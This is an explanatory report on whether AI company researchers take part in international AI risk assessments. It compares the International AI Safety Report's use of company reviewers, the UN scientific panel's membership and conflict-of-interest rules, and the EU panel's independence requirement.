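# Including or excluding AI company researchers from international AI risk assessments

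## Which assessments are at issue, and what roles can company researchers have?

An international AI risk assessment is a report in which experts from many countries summarize for governments what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. The experts mostly review existing research rather than run new experiments. They weigh studies that disagree, identify questions on which nobody has good evidence, and usually don't recommend policies. Governments and international bodies commission these reports partly because few of them could do the work themselves. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that most countries lack the expertise to assess "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones.

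Companies have that expertise. According to the panel, the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. A scientist who has trained or tested such a model is therefore likely to work for a developer (a company that builds general-purpose AI models, or a "provider" in EU law). Whoever sets up an assessment has to decide whether that scientist may help write it, and three bodies have each decided differently.

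The *International AI Safety Report* (hereafter the Safety Report) began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when the UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of the science. The contributor lists in the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) show that more than 30 people write it and that company staff only review drafts.

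The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) to report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to the panel's *Panel Members* page.

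Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts (the EU panel). The European Commission announced the appointment of its 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The implementing regulation on EUR-Lex requires panel members to be independent of any AI provider.

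The EU panel fits the definition of an assessment only loosely, but it belongs in the comparison because it has the strictest rule on company staff. Its members advise a regulator and can alert it to systemic risks, whereas the Safety Report and the UN panel's reports are surveys for policymakers in general. Diplomats discuss the UN panel's findings at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the panel's next annual report for that meeting is due in May 2027. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, so the three bodies do not represent rival camps of scientists.

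### Seven roles, from most to least power over the text

Taking part in an assessment can mean anything from running it to having a paper in its reference list.

The chair and lead writers decide what the report is about. In 2026, after consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The chair and lead writers can also settle disputes between chapters, overrule a reviewer and choose which findings open the summary.

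A voting member shares in the decision to adopt the text. The term fits the UN panel only loosely, because the panel issued its first report by "broad consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. Its members have the final say on their findings, which the UN neither reviews nor approves, according to the panel's *FAQ*. They also draft and review, because the General Assembly required candidates to commit to both. Under a consensus rule, a member can hold out until colleagues soften or delete a sentence, but one member in forty cannot insert a finding that the others reject. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much influence a single objection has on the UN panel. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain what happens to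 minority positions.

A contributor to a working group drafts part of the assessment, such as a section of a chapter or a brief on one theme. People in more senior roles can rewrite the draft, but the contributor has already chosen the studies and put them in order, and an editor who does not know the field may never notice what the contributor left out.

An adviser without drafting rights comments on plans and drafts but does not write the report. The Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, has this role. An adviser can point out a missing topic before the outline is final. Under the procedures that the UK government summarised in *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024), the writers can record a dissenting view in the report if a disagreement persists.

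The Safety Report gives companies the role of reviewers, who comment on a draft once it has taken shape. A reviewer can correct a wrong number, object to a misreading or point to a paper the writers missed. The writers use comments "where appropriate", and they decide when that is the case.

A witness answers questions and may never see a draft. The General Assembly allows the UN panel to consult outside experts informally, and the EU panel can hold hearings with stakeholders and publish the records, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. A witness can change what the writers believe, but the writers decide what to include.

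An assessment can cite company researchers who have no formal role in it and may not know it exists. The 2026 Safety Report, for example, cites work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, among other companies. Being cited gives researchers no say over the assessment's wording, but they had a say over which experiments to run and which results to publish.

This last role complicates the ranking, which is based only on power over the text. If only one company has measured something, its paper may determine what the assessment says about it, even if a strict membership rule keeps the company's researchers off the panel. Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN panel based its claims about AI capabilities largely on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though its members had warned that developers test their own systems.

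### Who counts as a company researcher

In this report, a company researcher is a scientist who currently works for a developer or another AI company. Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, are clear examples. Both sit on the UN panel.

Others on the same panel are harder to classify. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of the software company Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford. Román Orús is a professor of physics and the co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing. Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski have academic posts, and each has co-founded a firm (Lelapa AI and MIM Solutions). Judged by their university affiliations alone, all four would count as academics. The founder of a small firm may have as much at stake as a salaried scientist at a giant one, or more, because the founder may have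 far more personal wealth tied to a single company. This can be true even if that company is a customer or a rival of the developers under assessment.

Researchers who leave a company may still have an interest in it. Jian Wang, another member of the UN panel, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab. Former staff in general may keep shares, so their wealth still depends on the company's fortunes, or they may have sold everything or left on bad terms. Readers cannot learn this from a job title. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the UN panel's report, so outsiders could not check what interests members had.

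Evaluators at independent testing firms are not employed by developers, but their firms may depend on contracts with developers and may need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model. The European Commission (2025) excluded providers' contractors as well as their employees in its call for applicants to the EU panel.

Money also reaches scientists and panels by less direct routes. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI providers have spent years setting up think tanks and winning over academia to influence regulators indirectly. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026), the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported close ties between the UN panel and donors who had financed AI companies. Checking who employs whom would reveal neither kind of tie. This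 report therefore refers to former staff, shareholders, contractors and grant-holders by those names and does not count them as company researchers.

### Conflict of interest, opinion, bias and capture

A conflict of interest is an interest, such as a salary or shares, that could affect a person's judgement or could reasonably appear to. The UN General Assembly counts financial, professional and personal interests. The definition describes a person's situation, so a conflict exists before the person starts writing and even if they judge fairly. A contract or share register can show that it exists.

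Having an opinion about AI risk is different from having a conflict of interest. A professor with no money in AI may be convinced that talk of catastrophe is overblown, while an employee of a developer may be convinced, against their own interest, that the employer's next model is dangerous.

The bias that matters in this debate is a slant in people's judgements. Proving it takes evidence, for instance that people with a certain interest read the same data more favourably than people without it. A salary is a reason to look for bias but does not prove it by itself.

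The literature uses these words inconsistently. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of academies of science, medicine and engineering, separates conflict of interest from "bias" in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*. By bias it means roughly a strongly held view, which it says a panel may need to balance an opposite one. The network asks prospective panel members to sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts, but the statement doesn't cover bias because the network considers it too subjective to judge.

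An institution is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to assess. A panel can avoid capture despite having several conflicted members, if the conflicted members judge honestly or the others outweigh them. Capture can also happen through a panel's funding or the evidence it depends on, even if no company employee is a member. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions. They said this was "not evidence of capture", but objected that nobody could rule capture out.

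Institutions commonly use disclosure and recusal to manage conflicts of interest. Disclosure means declaring one's interests to the appointing body or the public, which lets others discount what a person says but leaves that person's power intact. Recusal means stepping out of the work on any matter in which one has an interest, so it removes power over that matter alone. It suits a member whose company features in one section, but works much less well for a developer's employee on a panel whose whole subject is developers' products. The General Assembly's resolution requires members of the UN panel to disclose their interests but has no rule on recusal. It also left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

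A firewall is a rule that lets people supply information but not decide what the report says. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) designed one in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, before the UN panel existed. Under their design, up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group, but a committee whose members had no direct industry ties would draft the annual report. The Safety Report's use of company researchers as reviewers is also a firewall, but it gives them a lesser role than working group membership.

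### The dilemma

People who want to include company researchers point to their access to information. Only developers see their systems in full, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, as the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote. A panel of outsiders working from published papers can therefore make mistakes that none of its members can catch. They may take a test score at face value when the answers were in the model's training data, or assume a safeguard works because they have not heard of its failures. In October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI that helps to build its successors, according to the European Commission. Much of the first-hand evidence on all three subjects is inside the companies whose staff the panel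 excludes. The InterAcademy Partnership says that the most competent people in a field often hold posts that appear to create conflicts of interest, and that those posts may be the source of insights a panel needs.

People who want company researchers excluded argue that governments use these assessments to judge how dangerous a product is, and that the maker's employees should not help write that judgement. They say companies already shape the evidence, and a seat on the panel would let them influence the conclusions too, while readers could not check what a company's scientist had argued for in private. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wants the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, partly because it expects AI providers to challenge regulatory decisions in court, and to win if the panel behind those decisions is not objectively impartial. On this view,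 even an honest company scientist's presence on the panel does damage.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well inside knowledge can be passed on. An assessment loses little by keeping company researchers out of the drafting if a witness or reviewer can pass on what matters, but it loses more if someone has to be present throughout the argument to see where it goes wrong. A company researcher bound by a strict confidentiality agreement may have little to offer in any of the seven roles.

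## How does the International AI Safety Report use company reviewers?

Companies' role in the Safety Report is to comment on drafts. The public record mostly supports this, though it shows that a few company staff took part in other ways. It contains very little about what the companies wrote or what the writers changed in response.

### From plan to final text

The 2026 edition took about a year. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led work on the previous edition, advised Bengio during a planning phase from February to July 2025. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, ran the drafting with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. In Bengio and colleagues' contributor list, none of these 33 people is employed by an AI developer. Most work at universities, research institutes and think tanks.

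A single writer can have a lot of influence over a section. The think tank CSIS, in *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), credits the section on technical safeguards to Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT. Developers build and run most of those safeguards, so an outsider writing this section can learn a lot from a company's comments.

According to Bengio and colleagues, outside subject experts read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the government-nominated Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers (including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton), and representatives of companies and civil society organisations.

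These groups read the same draft but have different rights. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) includes principles and procedures under which the advisory panel meets at least twice while a report is being written and sees a near-final version. Panel members who still disagree at that point can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Chair makes the final decisions on scope, choice of writers and wording.

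The procedures do not mention company reviewers. No public rule covers how long a company has to comment, whether the writers must respond, or what happens if the company thinks they have made a serious mistake. If the writers reject a company's objection, the company does not get a footnote recording its disagreement.

These procedures formally covered only the interim report and the first full report, and the UK government intended to revise them before any later edition. By July 2025, the only change to its page about the *International AI Safety Report* procedures was a new list of panel members. The hundred-word description is therefore the main public account of how companies take part in the 2026 edition.

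### Which companies review

Companies had no visible role in the 2024 interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which thanked five UK-based organisations, none of them companies, and three individuals for comments. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was the first to list industry reviewers, with 14. The 2026 edition listed 18.

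| Kind of organisation | Industry reviewers in 2025 | Industry reviewers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai | Anthropic, Cohere, Domyn, G42, Google DeepMind, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Platform for sharing models | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Testing and security firms | Advai, Harmony Intelligence | Advai, Harmony Intelligence |
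| Other companies | Deloitte, Lelapa AI, Shutterstock | Deloitte, Digital Umuganda, Qhala |
| Unclear from the name | none | HumAIn |

Developers make up more than half of the 2026 list on any reasonable count, although some companies are hard to classify. Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models but also trains some of its own, and HumAIn may be the Saudi developer Humain or a smaller firm with a similar name.

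OpenAI was the most notable company missing from the reviewers in 2025. Between the end of writing on 5 December 2024 and publication, OpenAI announced early test results for its model o3. Bengio thought them important enough to add a Chair's note at the front of the report, where he had to write that no public information existed about what o3 could do in real-world use. Someone at OpenAI presumably knew more, but may not have been free to tell him.

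OpenAI joined the list in 2026, and Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company on the 2025 list, was no longer on it. The 2026 edition has a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but its reviewers include nobody from the Chinese companies that make many of the best ones. Amazon, Mistral and xAI are missing from both lists. Nobody has published how the secretariat chooses whom to invite, so outsiders cannot tell whether the missing companies declined or were never invited.

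Having eleven competing developers comment on one draft offers some protection, because if one oversells its safeguards, another has a motive to object. This helps much less where developers share an interest, for example in how the report describes the industry's transparency.

The list also names companies rather than people. A comment from "Microsoft" could come from a scientist who has run the relevant experiments, a policy team or a lawyer, and readers can't tell which. Bengio and colleagues call these reviewers "representatives", which suggests that they speak for their employers. The formal review therefore goes through companies, and their researchers take part only if the company passes the draft to them.

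The list of civil society reviewers is longer, with 30 organisations in 2026. One is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, so the tally of 18 slightly understates industry's presence. Several of the others also have staff on the writing team. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, employs one of the three chapter leads, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute also employ writers. No reviewing company does, so a developer that finds the text too close to the outlook of safety-minded think tanks can say so in its comments but has no colleague among the writers who discuss them.

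### Company staff outside the formal review

Besides the organisations, Bengio and colleagues thank 71 "informal reviewers" by name but do not list their employers. At least three worked for developers at the time. Allan Dafoe worked on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, James Manyika was a senior executive at Google, and Kush Varshney was a researcher at IBM. The list also includes former staff, such as Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, who both left OpenAI in 2024.

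Some of these 71 people were probably the outside experts who read the early drafts, although Bengio and colleagues do not state who read what or when. If Dafoe or Varshney was among them, a company scientist could have suggested changes while a section's structure was still open, months before the formal company review. That might well be good for the report, but readers cannot find out which company employees saw which drafts, even by looking up all 71 names.

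People from companies can also take part through the advisory panel. Governments choose its members, and some have chosen people from business. The July 2025 list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* names Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony Group, as Japan's nominee and José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of LobsterTel, as Mexico's. Both are also in Bengio and colleagues' author list for the 2026 edition. The Philippines nominated Dominic Ligot of the firm CirroLytix for the first two reports.

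Kitano is the clearest case of a company researcher in an advisory role. The OECD's profile page, *Hiroaki Kitano*, lists him under "business" and mentions that he also runs Sony's research company. He has the right to attend meetings and to have a dissent noted, which Anthropic and OpenAI lack. Sony does not compete at the frontier of general-purpose AI, so his conflict of interest is milder than a Google DeepMind employee's would be. Still, the procedures let the governments nominate anyone they choose, so if developers' staff have stayed off the panel, it is because no government has nominated one.

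### Was there "no industry influence"?

On the web page for its *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government states, "There was no industry or government influence over the content." In the next sentence, it describes a review with "valuable input" from civil society and industry leaders, and adds that the Chair and writers considered all the feedback and included it "where needed".

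The claim is false if influence means any effect on the text. When writers include a company's comment, the company has affected the content, and Bengio thanked industry reviewers in his foreword because their feedback had improved the report.

The claim holds up better if influence means control. Nothing on record suggests that a company could insert or block a sentence, and the procedures give the final decision to the Chair. But a company can still shape a report by supplying an argument that the writers find convincing, or by raising so many small objections that a tired writer softens a paragraph. Full discretion means the writers don't have to take orders from companies, but they can still be persuaded, and review would have little point if they couldn't be.

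The part of the claim about governments is even weaker. The UK commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) hosts part of the secretariat. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises the Chair on which writers to appoint. This is ordinary administrative work, but it gives civil servants more contact with the text than any company has.

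The reports themselves are worded more carefully. The 2024 and 2025 editions state that the independent experts *writing* the report had "full discretion over its content", and the 2026 edition reserves this discretion for the "independent writing team". The 2026 abstract is looser, mentioning over 100 contributing experts and then giving "these independent experts" full discretion. Read literally, that would include Sony's chief technology officer and the many civil servants on the advisory panel. The narrower wording fits the process that Bengio and colleagues describe, so it is more reliable.

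### What writers and advisers have to declare

One of the 2024 principles is that reports should be transparent about contributors' interests, but the procedures don't define an interest, mention a declaration form or name anyone who would check one. The only information the published editions give about a contributor's interests is an affiliation, and the tables of contents for 2025 and 2026 include no section for declarations.

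The secretariat may collect declarations of interest privately. Tucker and colleagues, in their criticism of the UN panel, point out that international scientific committees handle these declarations very differently. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' individual forms in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standing committee review its experts' forms in confidence. No public document shows whether the Safety Report does either.

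A listed affiliation can reveal an interest that comes from a contributor's current job, but it reveals much less about past jobs. Bengio's entry now includes LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory where he is scientific director. Hinton is listed under the University of Toronto, though he worked at Google until 2023. Ya-Qin Zhang, another senior adviser, is listed under Tsinghua University and is a former president of Baidu, a Chinese developer. Girish Sastry, a member of the writing group, is listed as "Independent" and co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on its model GPT-3.

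These careers are all public knowledge, and Hinton has become one of the best-known critics of the industry he left. The entries leave out whether any of these people still hold shares in a former employer.

The secretariat has taken more care over contributors who later joined AI companies. The computer scientist Pascale Fung was a senior adviser to the interim report and the 2025 edition, and both include a note that she contributed before joining Meta. The 2025 edition has a similar note for Olubayo Adekanmbi, who went to EqualyzAI. Fung is not among the senior advisers for 2026. Bengio and the secretariat seem to regard a job at a developer as incompatible with being a senior adviser, but they have published no such rule.

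The report does not appear to restrict staff of evaluation organisations. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research helped write the 2026 report, and Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, was an informal reviewer. Apollo has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it depends on developers for access. The report covers both model testing and the developers whose models Apollo tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows how such a tie can matter. Two of its staff were writers for the 2025 edition. Bengio's note on OpenAI's o3 model used scores on several tests, including FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's money. Nothing suggests that the two writers worked on the note or that the scores were wrong. But readers of the contributor list would have learned only that two writers worked at Epoch AI, not that OpenAI had paid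 for one of the tests used to assess its model.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses an asterisk to mark references that come mainly from AI companies, but it has no equivalent mark for contributors. The Second Key Update, a short report between the two full editions, uses the asterisk throughout (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

### What company comments changed

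Very little is known about how company comments have affected the report. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that feedback from industry and civil society had made the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been". That appears to be the only public statement on the subject by Bengio, the writers or the companies. It suggests that reviewers got material added, but Bengio doesn't give an example, separate the companies' contributions from those of charities and think tanks, or say whether reviewers got anything removed.

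At a panel discussion in February 2026, Clare said that over 30 experts write the sections and "hundreds of people" review them, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). He compared the project to the IPCC's reports. The UK government had already said, when it announced the report's principles, that they drew on the IPCC's practice. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, but the Safety Report publishes neither.

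It is unclear whether any company commented on the Second Key Update, which is largely about developers' own safeguards. Bengio and colleagues thanked three individuals for comments but no companies. Yet the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) page names Harmony Intelligence among the country's "civil society and industry contributors". Either the firm commented and wasn't credited in the document, or the Australian government reused the names of Australian reviewers of the main report.

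The finished text offers some indirect evidence. The 2026 edition lists AI companies' economic incentives among the obstacles to transparency, as heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026* points out. The Second Key Update reports that attackers who get ten tries still break through models' defences about half the time. Company reviewers evidently did not keep criticism of their industry out of the 2026 edition. But a reader who sees only the final version cannot know whether the criticism was harsher in the draft, or whether a company's correction made it more accurate.

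## Why does the UN scientific panel include company employees?

The UN has never published a reason for putting company employees on its panel. The General Assembly's resolution neither invites nor bars them, so they could apply. The diplomats who negotiated the panel's rules in 2025 argued hardest about how much power governments should have. On company ties, they settled for asking members to disclose their interests.

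### The advisory body that proposed the panel

The idea for the panel came from a group that included company executives. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of just under 40 experts. James Manyika of Google co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government official. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The group's final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the FAQ of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

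By the time governments began negotiating over the panel, the UN was used to having executives in its expert groups on AI. But the Advisory Body gave the Secretary-General policy advice, and readers of such advice expect a Google executive to see things partly from Google's side. The panel produces scientific assessments, which are supposed to be valid regardless of who wrote them. The precedent helps explain why the UN did not find company members odd, but it does little to justify including them.

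Virginia Dignum, who wrote the July 2026 criticism of the panel with Tucker and colleagues, disclosed in it that she had been a member of the earlier Advisory Body.

### How the conflict-of-interest clause changed in 2025

Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain ran the negotiations. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the first consultations in February, proposed stricter membership criteria than anything that followed. It called for independent experts chosen for "scientific merit and rigor, impartiality and expertise", with a selection committee to oversee nominations. A committee that had to judge impartiality might well have rejected an AI developer's employee.

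Less than three weeks later, the first full text (the "zero draft") dropped impartiality from the criteria for choosing members. The criteria were now expertise, a mix of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance. The draft mentioned impartiality only in the clause on disclosing interests that might affect a candidate's impartiality. It also split the panel into a 20-member Expert Committee to run the work and a 40-member Advisory Committee to contribute to it.

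Industry groups welcomed the draft's approach to conflicts and asked for more seats. CCIA (2025), an association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, called it "essential that the Panel include representatives from industry". It added "multistakeholder" before each committee's name but did not change the disclosure clause. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) argued that the panel should hear from company scientists because they made many of the breakthroughs in AI.

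Both groups asked for "representatives", which is hard to reconcile with the draft's rule that members serve in a personal capacity. The ICC supported both representation and personal service in the same document and did not try to reconcile them. It also asked what the draft meant by "model biases" and wanted the panel to highlight existing efforts and best practices as well as gaps. A member who shared those preferences could bias an assessment even if every fact in it were correct.

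Civil society groups were worried about companies, but they did not ask for a ban on company employees either. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), seven organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, called for strong safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance". Their only concrete proposal on interests was that members keep disclosing them after appointment, whereas the zero draft required disclosure only at nomination.

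Revisions 2 and 3 both changed the disclosure clause, and the membership caps kept changing until the final text. The dates below come from the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

| Text | Is disclosure compulsory? | What candidates disclose | When | Caps and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Yes ("shall") | Financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence | At nomination | Equal shares of the Advisory Committee's seats for each UN regional group |
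| Revision 2, 4 June | No ("encourages") | All actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest | At nomination and afterwards | None |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Yes ("requires") | All conflicts of interest | At nomination and afterwards | Two members per nationality; no UN employees |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Yes ("requires") | All conflicts of interest | At nomination and afterwards | Two members per affiliation; no UN employees |
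| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Yes ("requires") | All conflicts of interest | At nomination and afterwards | Two members per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |

Revision 1, from 15 May, merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and had an Independent Appointment Committee choose its members. Member states would have picked half of that committee's 20 members and the Secretary-General the other half, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Revision 2 dropped the appointment committee and had the Secretary-General recommend a list of members to the Assembly.

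Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called revision 2 "a clear regression", mainly because it gave states more control over appointments. The change also removed an appointment committee that could have examined each candidate's interests, including company ties, and refused some candidates. That job fell to the Secretary-General's staff, who also had to find a list that the Assembly would accept.

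Revision 2 had the broadest disclosure provision of any draft, but also the weakest. It covered even perceived conflicts of interest, but only "encouraged" candidates to declare them. The covering letter from the United Nations (2025) says that the draft drew on member states' edits and on compromises between them, but does not identify who wanted the word "encouraged".

Revision 3 made disclosure compulsory again and dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes this as stronger language on conflicts. The requirement is stricter, but the range of conflicts it clearly covers is narrower. For example, a professor whose laboratory runs on computing time donated by a developer may be sure that this does not affect her judgement. She would have had a perceived conflict to declare under the wording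 of revision 2, but under the final wording she can decide that she has no conflict. The resolution does refer to interests that "may affect" impartiality, which a scrupulous candidate would read broadly, but each candidate decides how to interpret the phrase. The change makes no difference to someone on a developer's payroll, whose conflict is obvious.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated revision 4 on 17 July, hoping it would be the last. They used a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a government objects by a deadline, and set the deadline for 1 p.m. the next day. The text that the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August differs in several places, so negotiations evidently continued. One late change restored the cap on nationality alongside the cap on affiliation.

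Neither the resolution nor any draft in the table bars company staff or limits the total number of seats industry can hold. Morse and colleagues had designed an alternative panel with a firewall and submitted it while the zero draft was under discussion.

### What the final rules ask of members

The UN General Assembly requires "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" from every candidate, and from every member for as long as they serve. It does not specify who reads the disclosures, how serious a conflict must be to disqualify someone, or what happens when a member's interests change. A candidate could declare a salary from a developer and a large block of its shares and still comply.

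The Assembly also did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It was stricter about donations. The resolution encourages companies, among others, to help pay for the panel through contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The public should therefore be able to find out if a developer pays for a member's flight, but has no right to know whether the member owns shares in that developer.

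Members serve in a personal capacity, which means they do not represent their employers and should not take instructions from them. The Assembly appointed each member as an individual, so a member who changes jobs presumably keeps the seat and the company cannot send a replacement. Membership is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so every member needs another source of income. A company researcher's employer keeps paying their salary and in effect donates their time to the panel. Universities do the same for professors, but most universities do not sell the products that the panel assesses.

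The cap on affiliation limits each company to two seats but doesn't limit the industry's total, so 20 companies with two employees each could in theory fill the panel. So far only universities have reached the cap. According to the panel's own list, ETH Zurich and Princeton each employ two members, and no company employs more than one.

The rules bar UN employees from the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that governments wanted to insulate the panel from UN agencies. The agencies compete for money and mandates, and some lobby governments to get them. Governments therefore thought that working for an interested organisation could disqualify a scientist, and they could have written the same one-line rule for employees of AI developers.

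That ban also weakens the argument that members serve in a personal capacity. A scientist at a UN agency could promise to serve as an individual just as sincerely as a scientist at Meta, but the Assembly did not consider that promise enough. The caps are easier to defend because they spread a small number of seats across countries and institutions. Still, if employers stopped mattering once members took their seats, there would be less reason to limit members by employer.

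The resolution has no rule on recusal, so the panel may have to write its own. According to Oweke, the Assembly left the rules of procedure open because governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". He expects the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules and then apply them to the colleagues who elected them.

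By July 2026 there was no public sign that the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had adopted rules of procedure. Its website had pages on its members, timeline and resources, but none on rules of procedure or declarations of interest. The only safeguards its FAQ mentions are disclosure and service in a personal capacity. The panel may have unpublished internal rules, and the public record does not show whether it has adopted any since.

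### Which company researchers got seats

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and about one in 65 got a place. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the selectors assessed everyone on expertise, then looked for a range of disciplines, a balance between regions and between men and women, and candidates from both developing and developed countries. The panel's description of the process does not mention anyone weighing conflicts of interest, although every applicant had to disclose them.

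Six of the 40 members have a post at a sizeable company on the panel's list:

| Member | Nationality on the list | Company post | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | Imaging and robotics |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta | Alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | AI for global challenges, with governments and non-profits |
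| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce | AI agents, generative AI and "AI for Trust" |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russian Federation | Managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank | AI governance and ethics |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing | Quantum computing and AI |

The number of company employees on the panel depends on who counts as one. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm, who must be the first four in the table. A broader count would add people with small firms of their own, such as Awa Bousso Dramé, chief executive of CoastGIS, and Tuka Alhanai, a founding partner of Ghamut who also leads research at NYU Abu Dhabi. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no employer for Haitao Song, one of the two Chinese members. It describes him as an expert who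 bridges "frontier technical innovation with high-level policy-making".

The two seats open to US citizens went to professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and not to any of the four members who work at American companies. The nationality cap therefore limits American scientists but has little effect on American companies, because they hire internationally.

Nobody on the list works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Mistral or a Chinese AI developer, though Jian Wang used to work for Alibaba Cloud. Without a list of applicants, outsiders cannot tell whether researchers at these companies did not apply or applied and were not selected.

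This weakens the usual case for including company researchers, which rests on their inside knowledge of the most capable models. Of the six, only Nickel's entry describes research on the risks of frontier AI. Savarese works on agents, which matter greatly for the question of control, and Barral is senior enough at Google DeepMind to know far more than a short biography can show. But Tadesse's work on health and development projects in Africa may be valuable to the panel without being the inside knowledge people mean when they argue that only developers understand their systems.

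The UN may have been choosing people who know how AI works in practice, some of whom happened to work for companies. The Assembly asked the panel to cover AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, and the open call asked for expertise in health, agriculture and industry. Someone who has tried to get an AI system working in a Kenyan clinic knows something useful about opportunities, whoever employs them. The panel itself lists the private sector as one of the backgrounds that make its membership diverse. This is a decent argument for having Tadesse on the panel, but it does little to justify the absence of any recusal rule when the panel turns to the safety of frontier models.

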